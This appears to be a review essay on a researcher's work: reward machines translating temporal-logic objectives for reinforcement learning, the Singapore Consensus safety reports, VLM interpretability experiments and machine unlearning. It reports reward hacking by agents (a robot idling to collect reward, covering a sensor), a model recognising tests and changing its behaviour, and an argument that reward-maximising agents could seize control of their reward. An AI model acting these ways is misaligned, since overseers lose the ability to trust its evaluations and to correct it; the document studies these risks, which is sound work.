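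Discounted reward, the most common kind in reinforcement learning, cannot do this. It loses a fixed fraction of its value for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a route that succeeds half the time after one step is worth 0.45, while one that always succeeds after 20 steps is worth only about 0.12. A factor close enough to 1 would reverse the order, but choosing one requires knowing the environment's probabilities. Le and colleagues therefore used the average reward per step over an infinite run, which does not penalise delay.

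Even then, the reward must depend on earlier moves as well as the current one. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step it can stay where it is or drive, and driving takes it to the station or back. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that makes one trip and then stays put forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never moves, because a single trip does not change an infinite average. So no such reward can favour the correct policy over doing nothing.

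The solution is a reward machine, a device with finitely many states that tracks the run and sets the reward at each step. For the car, it needs three states, one each for no visits, one visit and more than one visit. The reward is 1 per step in the second state and 0 in the others. The average reward is then 1 for a car that visits exactly once and 0 for any other car.

Le and colleagues proved that every ω-regular objective, meaning any property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, has an optimality-preserving translation into reward machines. The result covers every LTL formula and settled an open problem posed by Rajeev Alur and colleagues. The construction starts from an automaton that tracks progress towards the objective, much as the automata in Ong's model-checking research tracked whether a program had closed its files. It then looks for loops in which the agent could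 stay forever while satisfying the objective, and rewards the agent for being in one.

A careless translation would itself allow reward hacking. For example, a robot that must repeatedly return to its charger might be able either to wait in the corridor or to go to the charger and back. The corridor and the charger both belong to a loop that satisfies the objective. If the machine rewarded the robot for being in either place, the robot could wait in the corridor forever, collect the full reward and never charge. Le and colleagues' machine instead fixes one action for each place in the loop, here going to the charger and coming back, and stops giving reward if the agent does anything else.

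The possible transitions may be unknown to the agent at first, so the full version of the machine also records every transition seen so far. It rewards loops that look sound given those transitions, and updates which loops it rewards when a new transition appears. A policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the objective, and the best achievable values of the two are equal. A policy within 1% of the best average reward is therefore also within 1% of the best probability, which is useful because exact optima are hard to find.

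### What the guarantee covers

Le and colleagues also gave an algorithm that learns an optimal policy "in the limit". In round *k*, it solves a discounted problem with a discount factor of 1 − 1/*k*, and allows an error of up to 1/*k* and a failure probability of up to 1/*k*². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy it produces is optimal.

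Nobody can tell when that round has arrived. Alur and colleagues had already shown that no algorithm can guarantee, with high confidence, a nearly optimal policy after any bounded amount of learning. With a safety property, for example, a loop that looks safe might have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each step. Failure is then certain over an infinite run, but a million trials would probably not reveal the risk. This is a serious gap for safety engineers, because every deployed system comes from a finite amount of training.

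The result also assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that can observe the state fully. The reward machine can be exponentially large because it may have to distinguish every possible record of past transitions, and 20 transitions allow more than a million records. If the designer knows in advance which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, a machine no larger than the original automaton is enough. The algorithm learns from a simulator, so its guarantee holds in the real world only as far as the simulator is accurate.

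The theorem removes one source of error, the step from a stated objective to a reward, for systems small enough to model in full. That is narrower than the claim in NTU's report on the keynote that Ong's research offers "a clear path toward safe-by-design reinforcement learning". Others are working on the same connection, which FMAI Lab's *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 conference tutorial from Imperial College London, calls an active area of research.

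### What a correct formula can leave out

A policy can satisfy a formula and still do something nobody wanted. The hospital robot's formula does not require it to avoid knocking over patients. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a delivery next year would count. The formula also relies on labels, so someone has to decide which events count as "hazard". If a sensor supplies that label, the reward machine may register the formula as satisfied because the robot has covered the sensor.

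Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Le and colleagues' theorem concerns verification. On validation, they can claim only that a formula is easier to understand than a table of rewards. This is a real advantage, because a reader can see that ◇goal has no deadline and add one, whereas the robot that refused to set out resulted from three reasonable-looking numbers. But it helps only with things that people know how to label. There is no agreed test for when a chatbot has misled someone, so most of the difficulty in specifying "always not misleading" would be in defining "misleading".

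A speaker at a seminar at NTU raised a similar doubt. NTU's abstract, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls the design of reward functions "tedious, error-prone, and inadequate for complex objectives". It suggests that logic can address some of the problems with reinforcement learning, then adds "or can they?"

Another objection is that the translated problem still trains an agent to maximise reward. In his NTU talk *The Loss of Control of AI*, Cohen (2026) argued that such agents have an incentive to take complete control of their reward if they can confidently do so, which would mean blocking human control. A better-specified reward does not obviously remove that incentive. Cohen's proposed remedies include constrained reinforcement learning, the general approach that Ong advocated in Budapest, but he warned that they seem bound to make systems less capable. A company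 that adopts them may therefore fall behind one that does not, which Cohen saw as a reason for international coordination.

### The Singapore Consensus

Ong has also worked on AI safety as an organiser. NTU's *Organising Team* lists him among the organisers of a dialogue between Singapore and Europe on digital trust and safe AI. His most prominent organising role is in the Singapore Consensus, a series of reports on priorities for technical AI safety research.

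The first grew out of a conference on 26 April 2025 that had more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Ong served on the eight-member Expert Planning Committee with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Tegan Maharaj and Ya-Qin Zhang. The committee prepared a consultation draft based on earlier research agendas, and the participants commented on it over several rounds.

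Song and colleagues treat specification as a much broader problem than the one LTL addresses. They compare a system that optimises its literal instructions to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. They add that one person's preferences can change or contradict each other, and that different people want different things. They call this disagreement "fundamentally unsolvable", although voting and similar procedures can manage it. One approach they suggest is the "assistance game", in which the system remains uncertain about what its user wants and tries to learn it. This is nearly the opposite of writing the objective as a formula in advance, though a system could use both.

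On verification, they say that formal methods can give a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, but present techniques cannot provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Nearer-term targets include proofs about code written by an AI or about the software that contains the AI. They also discuss building systems from small verified components, and translating part of what a model has learned into a conventional program that a computer can check. The last idea would suit Ong's background, since it turns a question about a neural network into one about a program.

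The second edition followed a conference in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) kept the earlier definitions of specification, validation and verification, and added societal resilience as a fourth main area of research because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased. The priorities for specification include preventing sycophancy, where a model affirms a user's harmful beliefs. A companion report covers the risks of AI agents.

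They also report that it is becoming harder to verify models by testing, because some can recognise a test and change their behaviour. The evaluator Apollo Research concluded for this reason that its tests of one Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A mathematical proof would not have this weakness, which strengthens the case for the research Ong favours, but these models are far larger than any that Le and colleagues' method could handle. The report covers general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which are closer to the petrol-station example.

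Ong's role in the second edition appears to have been smaller. He sat on a 14-member steering committee that, like the conference participants, received the draft for comment. The lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev.

Neither edition is good evidence of what Ong personally thinks. Both are meant to record broad agreement among more than 100 people, and neither identifies who proposed or resisted a given passage. All four parts of his Budapest roadmap appear in the 2025 report, which came out of a conference held only weeks earlier. He may have argued for them on the committee, taken them from the discussion, or shared an agenda that was already common in the field. He probably considered the reports worth supporting, but he may not endorse every claim in them.

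The 2025 report quotes a finding that expert opinion "varies greatly" on whether humans could lose control of AI within the next several years, with some experts calling it implausible and others likely. Ong's seat on the committee doesn't show which view he holds, and he did not address the question in the 2023 interview or in the parts of the Budapest keynote that NTU reported.

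## Co-authored papers on vision-language models and machine unlearning, 2024–2026

Ong has co-authored papers on two of the four parts of his Budapest roadmap, mechanistic interpretability and machine unlearning. Other people led both papers, so they are better evidence of what he has worked on than of what he thinks.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Clement Neo, then at NTU, did the work during an internship with the ERA-Krueger AI Safety Lab, and Philip Torr's group at Oxford acted as host and provided computing power. According to the contribution statement, Neo conceived the study, ran the experiments and led the writing, while Ong "contributed to the writing and literature review". Fazl Barez was the primary adviser, and the paper does not describe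 Ong as Neo's supervisor.

### How LLaVA takes in an image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Neo and colleagues mainly studied LLaVA 1.5, which joins an image encoder called CLIP to a language model. The language model has more than 95% of the parameters.

LLaVA crops an image to a square and divides it into 576 patches. CLIP turns each patch into a vector, and a small adapter network converts that vector into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the resulting 576 visual tokens together with the user's question. Each layer then updates the vector at every position, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier positions. The vector at the last position determines the next word of the answer.

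If an image patch shows a car, its visual token does not match the model's vector for the word "car", so it was unclear where the model stored information about an object. The information might be in the tokens for the patches that show the object, or in "register tokens", a few background tokens with unusually large vectors that seem to hold information about the whole image.

### Erasing parts of the image

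Neo and colleagues replaced selected visual tokens with an average visual token and checked whether LLaVA could still identify the object. The average token resembles a normal input but contains no information specific to the image.

The photographs came from COCO, a standard collection, and each contained few objects and only one example of the target object. A model can sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, so Neo and colleagues kept only images in which LLaVA identified the object when it was visible but not when noise covered it. This left 4,318 images. They asked the model to describe each image and, separately, to say whether it contained the object. They also asked open questions, such as "What is on the bed?", about another 100 images that they chose by hand.

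The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. The gradient-selected tokens are the ones a standard attribution method rated most important to the model's answer.

| Tokens erased | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Gradient-selected | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
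| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

An object's position thus indicated the location of the information more accurately than the attribution method did. Neo and colleagues had to erase about 100 gradient-selected tokens to do as much damage as erasing 33 tokens from the object and its edges.

According to the abstract, accuracy falls by "over 70%" when object-specific tokens are removed. For LLaVA 1.5, the drop is that large only when adjacent tokens are also removed, and even then not on yes/no questions. For a second model, LLaVA-Phi, the figure holds on all three tasks. The adjacent tokens may matter because CLIP lets patches exchange information, so some of the information that identifies an object can end up in the tokens next to it.

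The LLaVA 1.5 percentages also seem to come from far fewer than 4,318 images. Except for the random-token results, every figure for the description and yes/no tasks is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests a sample of about 39. The gap between 72% and 49% would then be nine images. The evidence from LLaVA-Phi is stronger because its yes/no figures fit a sample of 488.

A larger test has since supported the main finding. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) used 2,248 objects and asked models to list what was in each image. Erasing the object tokens alone cut the accuracy of the smaller LLaVA 1.5 model from 58% to 19%. Erasing the same number of gradient-selected tokens cut it to 44%, and erasing as many random tokens cut it to 57%. The pattern was similar in InternVL 3.5, a newer model with a different image encoder. Erasing register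 tokens made almost no difference in any of the models.

The finding does not extend to every question about an object. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) erased the tokens of one of two objects and asked Qwen2.5-VL how the objects were arranged, for example whether one was to the left of the other. Accuracy barely changed, from 96% to 95%, although the model's success rate at drawing a box around the erased object fell from 85% to 20%. The surrounding tokens apparently still revealed the rough layout. Accuracy was also stable in the smaller LLaVA 1.5 model, but that result means little because the model scored 25% on this four-choice test before the erasure, no better than guessing.

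### Reading visual tokens as words

The second experiment used the logit lens, a technique for translating a model's internal vectors into words. A language model scores every item in its vocabulary as a possible next word by multiplying the final-layer vector at the last position by a matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from any position and layer, and takes the highest-scoring item.

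In LLaVA's later layers, many visual tokens decoded to words for what their image patches showed. On a patterned sweater, some gave "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and others gave "cross". There was little reason to expect this, because LLaVA's developers never trained it to predict anything at the visual tokens, whereas in text each position's vector gradually becomes a prediction of the next word.

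To measure this, Neo and colleagues took 170 images with larger objects and found the layer that worked best for each. In that layer, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches decoded to its name. For Qwen2-VL, the figure was 6.5% of visual tokens. They suggest that this refinement towards words occurs generally in VLMs built with adapters, but 6.5% in one other model is weak evidence. The measure is strict, though, since "diam" on a sweater counts as a miss.

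A model does not necessarily use the words that can be decoded from its tokens. In a picture of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the apples. Erasing those tokens did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions. Neo and colleagues concluded that the numbers might be a by-product of the language model's own processing.

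Later work suggests that the logit lens misses most of what is there. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared visual tokens with the vectors that words produce inside whole sentences, taken from several layers of the language model. A patch of a tall building, for instance, matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. Across 15 VLMs, this method made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, against 24% for the logit lens. The judge was another AI model, whose verdicts agreed substantially with human ones. (The 24% is not comparable with Neo and colleagues' 23.7%, because Krojer and colleagues counted any relevant description and averaged over layers.)

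Krojer and colleagues also found that most visual tokens were interpretable from the earliest layers. In Neo and colleagues' paper, by contrast, tokens became readable only as they passed through the model. Some of that apparent change probably comes from the logit lens, which compares every layer with the model's output vocabulary and so tends to work best near the final layer.

### Blocking attention

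In the third experiment, Neo and colleagues studied how information about the object reaches the last position, where the model produces its answer. They blocked attention between chosen positions in about ten layers at a time and tested LLaVA on the 100 open questions.

Blocking the last position's access to the object's tokens and those next to them had no effect in layers 1–10, but eliminated 18% of correct answers in layers 15–24 and 11% in layers 21–31. Blocking access to the rest of the image had the largest effect in the early layers, where it eliminated 12% of correct answers. This suggests that the model takes in the context before the object.

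They also tested an idea from earlier research, that a VLM might store a summary of the image in the last row of visual tokens. Blocking information from flowing into that row had no effect in any layer, so LLaVA does not need such a summary to identify objects.

However, LLaVA still gave 67% of its correct answers when Neo and colleagues blocked the object and adjacent tokens in every layer, so the information must often have had another way through. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) later identified two routes. The last position can get information directly from the visual tokens, or the information can first move into the words of the question.

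Salazar and colleagues tested which route a model normally uses by running it on two images with the same question but different answers, then copying the vectors for the question's words from one run into the other. If the answer switched, those words must have been carrying the visual information. For identifying objects in photographs, 97% of answers did not switch, which supports Neo and colleagues' conclusion. For spatial relations, 91% switched. Even for objects, giving the model a list of permitted answers shifted it towards the route through the question.

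The main model in these tests was Qwen3-VL. Blocking its direct route had almost no effect on accuracy, even for identifying objects, because the model used the other route instead. Blocking attention therefore shows whether a model can manage without a route, but not necessarily whether it normally uses that route. Neo and colleagues seem to have reached the right answer for object identification, though their method alone could not have established it.

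Which layers seem to matter also depends on what researchers block. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that LLaVA's early to middle layers mattered most, but they cut off the object from all the text that followed, whereas Neo and colleagues cut it off only from the last position. The two results are compatible if information about the object spreads to other words before it reaches the last position.

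Neo and colleagues had warned that their results might not apply to very different models or to harder tasks such as multi-step reasoning. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the software among tools that support only one model each. Neo and Ong have since worked on this problem with Yongsen Zheng and Kwok-Yan Lam in *Spectra* (2026), which presents an interpretability library for VLMs.

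### Removing data and removing capabilities

Erasing a visual token removes information about one image but doesn't change what the model learned in training, such as what a dog looks like. Machine unlearning is meant to change this learned information, which is stored in the model's parameters.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews whether unlearning could make AI systems safer. The paper has 19 authors, and Barez led the project and wrote most of it. Ong appears in the third of four rows in the author list, and a note identifies the first and last rows as the main contributors. The contribution statement in the January 2025 version does not mention Ong or six of the other authors. He presumably agreed with the paper's general argument, but there is no sign of which parts, if any, he contributed.

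The argument depends on a distinction between removing data and removing capabilities. When someone asks a company to delete their personal information from a model, the ideal result is clearly defined as the model that the company would get by retraining from scratch without that information. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) also uses this definition. Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, so researchers try to approximate that result by modifying the existing model.

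There are several ways to do this:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the parameters to make the unwanted text less likely, but it tends to damage unrelated knowledge as well.
- **Task vectors** require a copy of the model with extra training on the unwanted material. If the original parameters are θ and the copy's are θ′, the difference θ′ − θ represents what the copy learned. Subtracting it from the original gives θ − (θ′ − θ).
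- **Representation misdirection** pushes the model's internal vectors towards random noise when a forbidden topic comes up. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that much of the effect comes from the noise, with the knowledge still in place.

Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the data to be removed is a set of identifiable records. Even for privacy, tests can show only that the information is probably gone, while the law treats deletion as all or nothing.

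A dangerous capability is harder to remove because it may not correspond to any specific set of records. It can arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, each harmless and useful elsewhere. A model stripped of everything it learned about one kind of cyberattack may still retain knowledge of programming and networks, and the ability to reason about them. Removing that knowledge too would make the model much less useful.

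This is a good reason to doubt that unlearning can guarantee safety, but Barez and colleagues report no experiments of their own on how often models rebuild the knowledge they have lost. Working something out from general knowledge is usually harder than recalling it, so unlearning could still make misuse more difficult without ruling it out. The protection would probably weaken as models get better at reasoning.

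### Relearning and dual use

There is more direct evidence that unlearning is often easy to undo. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of further training, sometimes on harmless and unrelated data, brought back knowledge that a model had supposedly lost. This suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge. The problem is most serious for models that outsiders can retrain, including any whose parameters are public. Some methods resist this kind of tampering better, but they are less efficient, less stable or more damaging to the model's ordinary performance.

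Dual-use knowledge poses a different problem, because security professionals need to understand the same weaknesses that attackers would exploit, and unlearning removes the information for both. Restricting access to the information would suit such cases better. Unlearning can also interfere with other safeguards, since a model without information about a type of software vulnerability may fail to detect it in the code it writes.

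Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning should be "one component in a broader safety framework, not a complete solution". They recommend using it to remove data where it works, and looking for other ways to control capabilities.

### Unlearning in 2026

Later research on VLMs gave more reason for caution. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods for making a model forget the faces of three celebrities while still recognising seven others. They then tried to recover the lost knowledge by adding related context to the question or by retraining the model. Many of the methods were vulnerable to these attempts, and they concluded that current approaches often hide knowledge without fully removing it. Forgetting a few named people is close to the data-removal task that Barez and colleagues thought most promising,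 so these failures matter more than a failure to remove a broad capability would.

*Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that after unlearning is applied to the language model inside a VLM, the model often fails to recall the target when asked in text alone, but can recover it when the full VLM receives an image. The proposed method prepares the language model in advance, using feedback from the whole VLM, so that later unlearning on text carries over to images. Compared with the best existing method on each measure, it lowered accuracy on the material to be forgotten by about 11 percentage points and raised accuracy on the material to be kept by about 20.

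Work on preventing relearning is at an earlier stage. The method in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* made forgotten information harder to restore in two artificial tasks, sorting points on a plane and completing sequences built from three symbols. Both are far simpler than removing a dangerous capability from a large model.
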